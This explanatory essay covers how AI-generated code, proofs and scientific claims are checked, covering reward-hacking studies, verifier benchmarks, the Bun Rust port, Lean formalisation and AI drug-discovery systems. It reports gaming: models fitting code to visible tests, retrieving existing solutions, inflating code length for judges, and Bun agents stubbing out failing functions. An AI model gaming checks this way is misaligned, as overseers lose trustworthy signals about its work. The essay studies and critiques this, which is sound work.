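Reward hacking means scoring well on a check without achieving what its author wanted. Suppose an agent has to write a function that identifies leap years, and it can see the tests for 2024, 2023 and 1900. A function that answers "yes" for 2024 and "no" for every other year passes all three tests but is wrong for 2028. Hidden tests with other leap years would expose the error.

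The same thing happens with numerical scorers. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes programs that raise their score by returning a type of value that the scoring code doesn't expect and handles wrongly. The study calls this meaningless progress.

The Qwen Team measured how often one of its models took such shortcuts while learning to repair software. An automated review found code fitted to the visible tests in 30% of attempts. These attempts passed less often than average (52% against 60%), perhaps because the team had already closed some of the easier loopholes. The model retrieved an existing solution in only 4.3% of attempts, but 72% of those passed. Reinforcement learning rewards attempts that pass, so training would tend to make retrieval more common.

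The team added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt, including commands, files opened and network access, and penalises suspicious patterns. An agent regularly reviews new attempts and adds the shortcuts it finds to the monitor's list. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of tasks the model passed by a monitored shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share it passed cleanly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The total pass rate therefore fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so anyone who looked only at test results would have picked the model that passed fewer tasks cleanly.

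This measurement has a weakness because the monitor that supplied the penalty during training also classified the shortcuts afterwards. A new kind of shortcut missing from its list would count as a clean pass.

### Four ways to reward a coding agent

The Qwen Team judges a verification signal on scalability (whether it is cheap enough to produce for training), faithfulness (how much of the user's intent it reflects) and robustness (whether it stays accurate on unusual inputs and as the model gets better at exploiting it). Most signals, in the team's view, manage only two of these. Unit tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover a thin layer of what people want. Model judges are scalable and faithful but easy to exploit, and expert review is faithful and robust but doesn't scale. The team tried four kinds of reward:

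| Source of the reward | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite with a monitor | Repairing existing software | Clean passes rose from 40.2% to 60.5% |
| Judge that operates the finished page | Building web pages | Score in human evaluation rose from 78 to 84 |
| Users' reactions | Everyday programming | Tasks solved on an in-house benchmark rose from 14.8% to 28.1% |
| Agent that inspects the finished project | Building a whole project from a description | Picked the best of up to four candidates 67.4% of the time |

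For web pages, the team first used a model that scored screenshots and source code against a checklist. It ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of comparisons between two pages. In training, models also learned to raise such judges' scores by writing longer and longer code. The team replaced the first judge with one that plans a series of clicks and keystrokes, runs them in a real browser, and scores what happens. With this judge, code length stayed stable.

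The user data came from 125,528 work sessions between the company's senior engineers and a coding assistant. A model labelled the engineers' replies as approval, disapproval or neither. Excluding opening requests, only 3.5% of the replies showed approval and 20% showed disapproval. Satisfied users usually move on to their next request without comment. Training on these labels also raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of repair tasks, from 54.2% to 59.8%. Senior engineers are probably better judges of code than most users, so feedback from the general public might work less well.

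The agent that inspects whole projects turned the description into a checklist and tested each item. Early versions often read the code without running it, and some fixed bugs before grading. Better instructions raised its accuracy at picking the best candidate from 57.9% to 67.4%, but a later version with more detailed rules reached only 59.6%. The team measured accuracy against each project's original test suite, so finding a problem that the suite missed does not raise the agent's accuracy.

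The team concludes from this that checking code has become harder than producing it, and that no fixed reward works indefinitely, so people must keep rebuilding the checks as models improve. The experiments support the second claim better than the first, because they show that training makes a fixed check less effective but don't compare the effort of checking code with the effort of producing it.

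### Testing the verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), AI researcher Jason Wei proposed the verifier's law, which states that the ease of training a model on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He judges verifiability by five conditions, including that checks are fast and that their results closely track quality. He reasons that a neural network learns most when it can take many training steps that each carry a strong signal. He also predicts that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets all five conditions.

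AlphaEvolve's results fit the law, and so does a finding from the Qwen Team. Faulty tasks, with unclear instructions or mismatched tests, were much more common among the tasks its model never solved, so some of the apparent difficulty came from bad checking. When the team removed faulty tasks from training, scores rose on two of three benchmarks and stayed about the same on the third.

Other results suggest that the most important condition, and the hardest to keep, is that the check follows quality closely. Software tests are fast and run in parallel, but in the unmonitored run the pass rate stayed high while clean performance fell sharply late in training. Training changes the solutions being checked, so a check that follows quality closely at the start can stop doing so later.

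Models have also learned tasks that violate the conditions. Once somebody built an approximate signal, they improved at web design, which people judge differently, and at tasks where a user's reaction may take hours to arrive. GPT-5 matched or beat experts 39% of the time on the GDPval tasks, which are slow to review. Progress there may come partly from skills learned on tasks that are easier to check. The law seems sound as a claim about how quickly and cheaply models learn, but too strong if it means that models will remain unable to do hard-to-check tasks. Wei's claim of proportionality is also hard to test, because the essay gives no scale for verifiability.

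### Can models write the tests?

If verifiers limit what models can learn, a natural next step is to have models write them. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write verifiers for 222 tasks, such as repairing software or handling customer requests. Each model saw only what an agent solving the task would see and wrote a program to judge solutions. The researchers then ran the programs on hidden cases, 4,993 in total, including unusual correct solutions and deliberate attempts to fool the verifier.

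The score is the percentage of correct solutions accepted plus the percentage of wrong ones rejected, minus 100. A verifier that gives the same answer every time gets 0, and a perfect one gets 100. The 19 models scored from 10.6 to 62.1. The best, GPT-6 Astra, accepted 67% of correct solutions and rejected 95% of wrong ones. In the cost formula, its false-reject rate was 33% and its false-accept rate was about 5%. Every model was better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones.

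In one batch of Astra's work, between 68 and 75 of the 222 verifiers, depending on the settings, rejected every solution, and these caused over 93% of the false rejects. One had to count the office items in a shop order, but its word list left out headphones, so it found two items instead of three and rejected all nine correct solutions. The agent never checked that a correct solution would pass. In other cases it did check, but only with a solution that shared the verifier's mistaken assumption.

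A verifier that rejects everything is usually easy to notice, because an agent never succeeds and a model in training never gets a reward. Running the verifier on one correct solution would expose the fault, but a new task may not have a correct solution yet. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) try to work around this problem in *Veritas*.

Veritas is a program that helps a language model write verifiers. It gives the model a list of the evidence the verifier will see, a library of 19,603 domain rules (mostly from finance and law), and nine short principles for writing checks. The evidence list matters because an agent can report that it cancelled a booking when it didn't, and only the database shows whether it did. The rules cover requirements that the task description leaves out, such as asking a customer to confirm before issuing a refund.

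The researchers compared Veritas with seven general-purpose agent programs, all running the same model, GLM-5.2. They measured agreement with the benchmarks' official verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Benchmark | Veritas | Best of the other seven | Worst of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
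| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 0.47 | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 0.55 | 0.47 | −0.20 |

Results vary widely with the same model, so the surrounding program matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues developed the three additions on tasks from the first two benchmarks and added the other benchmarks later, so the lower two rows are the fairer test. Veritas still leads there, but its kappa of about 0.5 is too low to justify merging code on its verdict alone. Zhang and colleagues also found that the generated verifiers erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, as in VerifierBench. The two papers share three authors, so their findings are not fully independent. Both papers screened out faulty tasks, which are common in public benchmarks, and treated the official verdicts on the rest as correct.

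### The port of Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and its command-line tool gets over 22 million downloads a month. Until 2026, most of it was written in the programming language Zig, which leaves developers to manage memory by hand. Mistakes in this caused crashes and memory leaks. Rust prevents many of these mistakes because its compiler rejects code that contains them. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, who created Bun, moved 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days with a pre-release version of the model Claude Fable 5. He now works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so his account is not neutral.

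Bun already had a suite of about 60,000 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million individual checks on Linux. The tests are in TypeScript, a language that Bun itself runs, so the same suite could check both the Zig and the Rust versions. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked on the translation at once. For each file, one copy translated the code, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. In the first complete test run, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 were still failing.

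In one episode that resembles reward hacking, Sumner asked the agents to make every part of the program compile, and they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. They also began writing long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped.

Sumner merged the port after every test passed on all six platforms. He checked that the tests were running, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted any. Computing cost about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers would otherwise have needed a year, though he says the team would never have attempted it by hand. Anthropic has shipped the Rust version inside its Claude Code tool since June. Simon Willison (2026), a developer who writes about these tools, found supporting evidence in his copy of Claude Code, which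 contained a Bun version number newer than any public release.

The suite gave strong evidence that the new program behaves like the old one in the situations the tests cover. It missed some regressions (things that worked before the change and broke after it), and by July the team had found and fixed 19. In one, a line that did necessary work sat inside a debugging check. Zig runs such a line in every build, but the Rust version drops it from the release build, so a feature that reloads web pages during development failed only in that build. In another, a placeholder value lowered the limit on long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

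The suite had also missed bugs before the port. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the new version fixes, although the Zig version had been tested with the same suite for years. Preserving the old behaviour would therefore not have been enough to make the new version correct.

Security needed separate work, so the team ran 11 rounds of automated security review after the merge. It also fed the parsers (the parts that read code and data files) 100 billion automatically generated inputs, which led to about 15 further fixes. About 4% of the Rust code is still in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler cannot guarantee that memory use is correct.

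The evidence on maintainability is mostly Sumner's own judgement. He had the agents translate almost line by line so that anyone who knew the Zig code would recognise the Rust, and he read much of the two versions side by side. Developers who join the project later will not have that familiarity with the Zig code.

A port is unusually well suited to testing, because the old program already shows what the new one should do. A new feature has no earlier version to compare against, so somebody has to decide what it should do before writing the tests. The $165,000 also excludes the work that Bun's developers had already put into the test suite.

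## Proof assistants and formal verification

Unlike a test suite, a proof can cover every possible input. But proofs can contain mistakes, and experts may need years to check a long one. The best-known example is Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. According to The Indian Express's account of Kevin Hartnett's book *The Proof in the Code*, referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* spent years reviewing the proof but could not certify it as a whole. Hales then looked for a way to have a computer check it.

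He worked mainly in the proof assistant HOL Light. Most recent work with language models uses Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013.

### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. This one defines what it means for a whole number to be even and proves that 6 is even:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem six_is_even : IsEven 6 := ⟨3, rfl⟩
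```

`IsEven n` means that there is a whole number k with n = 2k. In the theorem, `IsEven 6` is the formal statement, and everything after `:=` is the proof term, which Lean checks. The term consists of 3, the value of k, and `rfl`, which is a valid proof only if both sides of the equation come out the same when calculated. Lean calculates 2 × 3, gets 6 and accepts the proof. With 4 in place of 3, Lean would get 8 and reject the proof.

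For a claim about infinitely many cases, the proof term is a function. In a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, the function takes their halves, j and k, and returns j + k as half of the sum, with a proof that the sum equals 2(j + k). Lean checks this one function instead of trying pairs of numbers.

Lean checks proof terms with a small program called the kernel. Terms for serious theorems are too long to write by hand, so mathematicians build them with commands called tactics. Tactics and language models do not have to be reliable, because the kernel checks the terms they produce.

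Lean's kernel cannot check whether a definition means what its author intended. Suppose the author defines n as even when some k satisfies `k = 2 * n`, having meant to write `n = 2 * k`. Every number would then count as even, because doubling any n gives a suitable k, and Lean would accept a proof that 7 is even. Someone has to read the definition to find the mistake.

### Placeholders and extra axioms

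Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a proof and continue working elsewhere. The editor puts blue double check marks beside a proved theorem, but the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that they also appear when the theorem depends on another one whose proof is only `sorry`.

The command `#print axioms` exposes such gaps by listing every unproved assumption behind a theorem. It should list at most the three standard axioms of Lean's logic:

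- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any non-empty collection.
- `Quot.sound` lets an author treat equivalent objects as equal.

The theorem depends on the truth of any other axiom in the list. If that axiom contradicts the rest of the logic, an author can prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

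Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how a bug can lead Lean to accept an invalid proof. The security company found that the logical definition of a string function in Lean and its compiled code gave different results for an extremely large position. One returned an empty string and the other returned the whole original. Lean's native evaluation option lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code. The company used it to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and from this derived Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, with Lean's blue check marks. The kernel was not at fault, and `#print axioms` showed the extra axiom that native evaluation adds. Lean's developers removed the mismatch five days after the report.

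The Lean reference distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. For high-risk cases it recommends a tool, comparator. A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, replays it through the kernel, and checks that it proves the same statement using only permitted axioms. AXLE, an online proof-checking service, also compares definitions, so it catches a submission that redefines a term such as "even".

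Even after this check, a user has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel, comparator, the isolation, and the person who wrote the statement. An optional second kernel reduces reliance on the official one, according to comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, but there is no similar option to reduce reliance on the person who wrote the statement.

### Finding a proof and translating a text

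Autoformalisation is the use of a model to translate ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's language. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that are both called autoformalisation. In proof search, the theorem's statement is already correctly written in Lean, and the model, guided by an informal argument, may return any proof that Lean accepts. In faithful translation, the model must translate every definition, theorem and proof in a text into Lean without changing its meaning.

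Proof search needs little human checking. Somebody has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, but not the proof, however long it is. Faithful translation needs much more, because somebody must compare every definition and theorem with the original, and every written argument too if the aim is to validate those.

In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into a Lean library of 45,000 declarations. All of them had passed Lean, but comparing each one with its source for five minutes would take 3,750 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Meta relied mainly on other models for this comparison. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at parts of the library. One examined a book for which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements were done, and could not find one without a fatal error. Another found that in algebraic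 geometry the system had proved exactly the results already in Mathlib, Lean's main community library, and failed on everything else. These comments cover only one or two books, so they give no error rate for the whole library.

Bastounis and colleagues show with a small example that proof search can turn a wrong argument into a correct proof. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a deliberately wrong proof, factorising the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claiming that both factors are non-negative. Both steps are wrong, since the factorisation gives −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It returned a proof based on the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Anyone who took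 Lean's acceptance of the proof as a check of the original argument would have wrongly concluded that the argument was valid.

In the next example, the written proof is correct, but the model's Lean proof uses a different argument. A symmetric matrix is a square grid of numbers that stays the same when its rows and columns swap places, and the trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. Both proofs show that the trace of A² is never negative for a real symmetric matrix A. The written proof first changes coordinates so that all entries of A off the diagonal are zero, which makes the trace of A² a sum of squares. The Lean proof skips this step and uses symmetry to show that the trace of A² is the sum of the squares of all the entries of A. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 3), that is 1 + 4 + 4 + 9 = 18. Lean therefore does not check the change of coordinates, which was the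 main idea of the written proof.

The model keeps revising its proof until Lean accepts it, and no step compares the accepted proof with the written argument. If that argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by departing from it.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that it can, because a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can make the fluid's speed grow without bound in finite time while its energy stays finite. About 10,000 agents working at once found the proof, and OpenAI published a Lean formalisation with the paper. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million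 Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the formal check gave mathematicians confidence that the result is correct.

That confidence applies to the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues compared two estimates in the paper with the closest Lean code and found that neither matched.

The first estimate concerns an equation Nφ = F on a torus, which is a square whose opposite edges join up. F is a known function, N measures the rate of change in one fixed direction, and φ is the solution. The estimate limits the size of φ and its first m derivatives by the size of F and its derivatives:

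- in the paper, ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- in Lean, ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Each subscript is the number of derivatives included in that measure of size, and the constants C and K depend on m. The paper's version uses four more derivatives of F than of φ, and the Lean version uses five.

Both arguments split F into waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers k, and solve the equation wave by wave. Solving can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, so the waves of F must shrink quickly as |k| grows for the total to stay finite. Each extra controlled derivative of F makes them shrink by about one more power of |k|. With four extra derivatives and one power lost in solving, the terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³. The number of pairs at distance about r from zero grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof makes the terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)⁴,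 so it needs a fifth derivative.

An estimate that requires more derivatives of F is weaker, so the Lean code does not prove the paper's version. The difference seems minor here. F is smooth, so it has derivatives of every order, and Lean accepted the final theorem with five-derivative estimates throughout the code.

The second mismatch is larger. To show that two solutions of the same problem must have the same velocity, the paper bounds a term that involves the difference in pressure. The paper's bound depends only on the local size of the difference in velocity, while Lean's also depends on how steeply that difference varies. Bastounis and colleagues say the two bounds are hard to compare. The paper cites a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof uses an easier fact about the same operation and fills the gap with another inequality. A likely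 reason is that a Lean proof can't use a published theorem without a formal proof of it, which favours facts that are easy to prove from scratch.

GPT-6 Astra pointed out each of these mismatches in a little over three minutes when Bastounis and colleagues named the passage and asked for discrepancies. They describe the manual comparison needed in such cases as delicate and highly time-consuming.

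They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true, but make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. They argue that the paper needs the same peer review as any other, because its intermediate steps could be wrong even though its conclusion is right. After only a preliminary look, they also predict mismatches in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Two estimates are enough to show that the Lean proof is not a faithful translation of the whole paper, but not how much of the rest differs.

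OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen himself thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. If both are right, the prize problem is settled, but no machine has checked the paper's own argument. The missing check matters a great deal to a mathematician who wants to reuse one of the paper's estimates or learn from it why such a flow breaks down, and little to someone who only wants to know whether it can.

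### A theoretical limit on translation

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their argument uses a harmless-looking definition. A mathematician lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients, picks one, and defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation built from that polynomial has no solution in natural numbers. The mathematician then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and notes that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

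The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if n exists, and for some polynomials it doesn't. For example, x + y − n = 0 has a solution for every n (take x = n and y = 0), so there is no smallest n without one. A faithful translator would have to notice this and refuse to translate the remark. The obvious Lean version compiles anyway, because Lean's function for the smallest element of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. The code therefore sets n to 0 and r to 1, and proves an identity about a number that the text never defined.

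The theorem is that when the equation has at least nine unknowns, no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial on the list, whether n exists. This holds even for an algorithm with a halting oracle, which would reveal whether any given program eventually stops. By making the condition on n more elaborate, Bastounis and colleagues get a series of such questions of unlimited difficulty. They informally summarise this by saying that faithful autoformalisation is harder than any computational problem, where "any" means any problem below a finite level in a standard ranking of difficulty.

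The theorem covers only a translator that must handle every possible text and always either translate correctly or report that no translation exists. It doesn't apply to a translator that may answer "I don't know". It also doesn't make any particular paper impossible to translate, just as Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving a particular program correct. A translator could write "if n exists" into the formal statement and leave a person to decide whether that is what the author meant. The theorem doesn't show how often real papers contain such definitions, so the failures in Meta's textbooks are better evidence about current systems.

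### What formalisation costs

In 2005, Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took about 40 hours of work (quoted in Cook, 2026, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*). According to The Indian Express, Hales says the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of proof scripts. Min, He and colleagues (2026) put the elapsed time at 11 years.

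Recent runs by models are much faster:

| Theorem | Who formalised it | Elapsed time | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | People | 11 years | About 20 work-years |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Dozens of Claude agents | 11 days | About 6 billion output tokens |
| Vinogradov's three primes theorem | Claude agents | 3 days | Three personal subscriptions |
| Navier–Stokes breakdown | GPT-6 Astra | 17 hours | Not given separately |

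OpenAI states that the agents found the Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and that formalisation and checking took another 17 hours. According to the technology site TNW, OpenAI puts the cost of the effort in the millions of dollars but gives no separate figure for the Lean work.

Cook compares the 17 hours with human labour. He multiplies the paper's 166 pages by 40 hours each, then by 20 because he assumes that a research page is 20 times harder than a textbook page. This gives 132,800 person-hours, nearly four orders of magnitude more. The factor of 20 is his own guess, and he compares person-hours with elapsed hours on an undisclosed amount of hardware. He also assumes that GPT-6 Astra formalised the 166 pages, but the Lean proof departs from the paper. The 17 hours are therefore the time it took to find a formal proof with the paper as a guide, which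 is easier than translating the paper.

Fermat's Last Theorem is a better comparison because a human project already existed. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started it in 2024 and expected it to take years. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean, following a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof with occasional high-level instructions from a researcher. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded once they shared a platform that recorded which theorems depended on which and kept statements separate from proofs. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and the tool comparator confirmed that the statement matches the one in Mathlib. Claude's 6 billion output tokens would cost $150,000 at an assumed price of $25 per million, not counting the text that the agents read.

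That price buys a true theorem but not necessarily a usable library. According to Anthropic's own walk-through of the run, most of the code is machine-written and not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. Users also had to repair their libraries constantly until Lean stabilised, because theorems written for one version could break in the next, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Not every new result gets a formal proof. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI had formalised 300 of the 719 results in its October release.

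### Proving software correct

Verifying software with the same methods requires a specification written as logic, the code, and a proof that the code meets the specification on every input. An author can write all three in Lean. Dafny is a programming language with specifications built in, and Verus adds them to Rust. Both turn the code and specification into logical formulas and pass these to an automatic solver, so the programmer writes hints instead of a full proof. This takes less work, but the user has to trust the solver and the translation into formulas, which together are much larger than Lean's kernel.

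This Dafny program finds the largest number in a list:

```dafny
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] <= m
  ensures m in a
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |a|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |a|
    invariant m in a
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> a[j] <= m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

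The `requires` line restricts the input to non-empty lists. The two `ensures` lines specify that the result must be at least as large as every number in the list and must itself be in the list. The `invariant` lines are the hints, and the solver checks that they hold before the loop starts and that each pass preserves them. When the loop ends, i equals the length of the list, so the last invariant covers the whole list and the specification follows for lists of every length.

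People have used proof assistants such as Lean to verify cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems, but even experts find the proofs time-consuming and error-prone, according to *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* from Galois, a company that specialises in this kind of work. Its author found that Claude Code, then a new tool, could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed a person to manage the project. The Fermat run suggests that current models need less guidance, but it followed a known proof of a true theorem. Code that a model has just written may be wrong, in which case no proof of its correctness exists and the model has to change the code.

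A valid proof does not rule out the problem of the sorting function that always returned an empty list. Without the line `ensures m in a`, a program could return the largest number plus 1,000 and Dafny would still verify it. When a model writes both the specification and the code, the easiest way to get a proof is to leave out the difficult requirement, so rewarding models for verified programs would reward this shortcut. A person can guard against it by checking the specification against known cases. For the list 3, 5, the specification should allow 5 and rule out 3 and 1,005.

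This program's specification takes two lines and is easier to read than the code. The specification of a payment system has to cover refunds, currencies, lost connections and simultaneous purchases. Like a test suite, it covers only the problems somebody has thought of. The proof also doesn't cover speed or memory use unless the specification includes them.

Users also run compiled code, but the proof is about the program's logical meaning. The string function that Trail of Bits examined behaved differently in Lean's logic than in the compiled version. A program that used it in the affected range could have produced wrong output despite having a valid proof.

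## Experiments and data analysis: checking empirical claims

Someone has to collect evidence to show that a drug helps patients, because a proof assistant cannot prove it. Researchers normally check a medical claim by searching earlier work, running an experiment, analyzing the data, having other researchers repeat the work, and running trials in patients. Language models have made the search and the analysis much faster but have so far done little to shorten the other steps.

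### From a hypothesis to a treatment

Dry age-related macular degeneration is a leading cause of blindness and has few treatments. In 2025 a system of agents called Robin suggested treating it with ripasudil, a drug that Japan has approved for glaucoma, a different eye disease. FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, built the system, which Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robin*.

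The user gives Robin the name of a disease. One agent searches the literature for possible causes and for laboratory tests that imitate them, and a language model ranks the proposals by comparing them in pairs. For macular degeneration, Robin drew on 151 papers and chose a test of phagocytosis, in which cells at the back of the eye swallow and digest debris shed by light-sensing cells. It then drew on about 400 papers to propose 30 existing drugs that might increase phagocytosis, and ranked them.

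Ripasudil blocks the enzyme Rho kinase. Other researchers had already suggested drugs of this type for the wet form of the disease, and one paper had shown that a similar drug, Y-27632, improves phagocytosis in weak cells from human donors. Robin's contribution was to connect these facts to the dry form. Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine said that Robin's validated hypotheses largely recombine published facts, according to Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026). In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, one of Robin's developers accepts that people can debate how obvious the idea was. A recombined idea can still lead to a good treatment, but somebody else is more likely to have already thought of it than of a strange idea.

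People on the FutureHouse team ran the experiments. They treated cells with each of Robin's top five candidates for an hour, added beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them, and measured the light from each cell three hours later. Robin had suggested fragments of light-sensing cells, but the team used beads because it had them available. Y-27632 worked, and Robin used the results to propose a second list. The team tested ten drugs from that list, and ripasudil did best.

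A data-analysis agent called Finch then found that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. Analysts of such data must decide which readings come from single living cells, and Ghareeb and colleagues point out that scientists make this choice differently. Robin can run the analysis ten times and combine the answers to allow for such differences, but all ten runs may make the same bad choice. Both analyses found that the drug works, but the size of its effect matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for a trial.

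According to Clinical Laboratory International, Robin's developers estimate that it cuts the intellectual work in one cycle from 872–937 hours to less than two. Those 872–937 hours are more than five months of full-time work for one person, excluding laboratory work. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) puts the whole project at two and a half months, from the idea of building Robin to submitting the paper.

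*Nature* published the work in May 2026, with a figure of 1.89-fold for ripasudil, close to that of the earlier human analysis. By then the team had also tested the approach in cells taken directly from human eyes. Robin had proposed another candidate, an experimental drug called KL001 that acts on the cells' daily rhythm.

The 2025 tests do not count as a replication because they all came from the team that built Robin. Replicating even a published experiment is slow. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ended in 2021, set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers and after eight years had completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. Missing details in the original papers caused much of the delay. An agent could help reconstruct a missing protocol, but somebody would still have to grow the cells. Where the original experiment had found a positive effect, the typical effect in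 the repetition was 85% smaller.

Clinical trials take longer and cost far more. Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the median trial used to approve a new drug in the United States cost about $19 million. Ripasudil may need fewer early safety studies because doctors already use it in the eye, but it still needs evidence that it slows the loss of sight, which a test of bead-swallowing cannot supply. According to Nature Asia, Robin's developers note that its candidates need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

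### Google's Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist is a set of agents built on Gemini models. Some agents propose hypotheses, one criticises them, and another runs a tournament of simulated debates between pairs of hypotheses. Each hypothesis gains or loses points under the Elo system used in chess, and a further agent combines and rewrites the top-rated ones. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) states that most of the computing goes into verifying hypotheses. Here verifying means comparing claims with the literature and databases, so the result is a better-filtered list of ideas that still need experiments.

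In one test, the developers asked Co-Scientist for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. It suggested KIRA6, which nobody had tested against this cancer. In the laboratory, KIRA6 killed leukaemia cells at concentrations up to 18 times lower than those that harmed healthy cells.

In another test, Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford University, asked the system for three drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring, and chose two more himself because they were prominent in the literature on the disease. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) reports that two of the system's three drugs blocked fibrosis in human liver cells and neither of Peltz's did. One of the successful drugs, vorinostat, blocked 91% of a damage response that can lead to scarring.

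With five drugs, this is weak evidence that the system chooses better than the expert. If two of the five would have worked whoever picked them, a random split would put both among the system's three 30% of the time. Peltz's method was also easy to beat, since researchers have had plenty of time to try the best-known drugs. *AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Inchai and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 14 drugs in all on small lumps of laboratory-grown liver tissue, and several of its authors work for Google. The evidence that vorinostat works in this tissue is stronger because it is a direct measurement, but it comes from one laboratory.

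The third test used a question about how antibiotic resistance spreads, which José Penadés's team at Imperial College London had already answered. Penadés explains in Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that his team deliberately set the system questions it had explored itself. Co-Scientist produced the same hypothesis in two days, while the scientists had taken about ten years. But those ten years included the experiments that showed the hypothesis was right, and the system did no experiments. The scientists had also already worked out which question was worth asking. This result was the easiest of the three to check because they only had to compare the system's answer with their own.

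### Kosmos and the accuracy of its statements

Edison Scientific, a company that shares researchers with FutureHouse, built Kosmos, a system that analyses existing data. The user supplies a data set and a broad goal. Kosmos then works for up to 12 hours, launching agents that analyse the data or search the literature. It records their findings in a shared store and uses them to choose the next tasks. In an average run, it completes 166 data-analysis tasks, runs 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. It then writes a few reports in which every statement links to the code or paper behind it.

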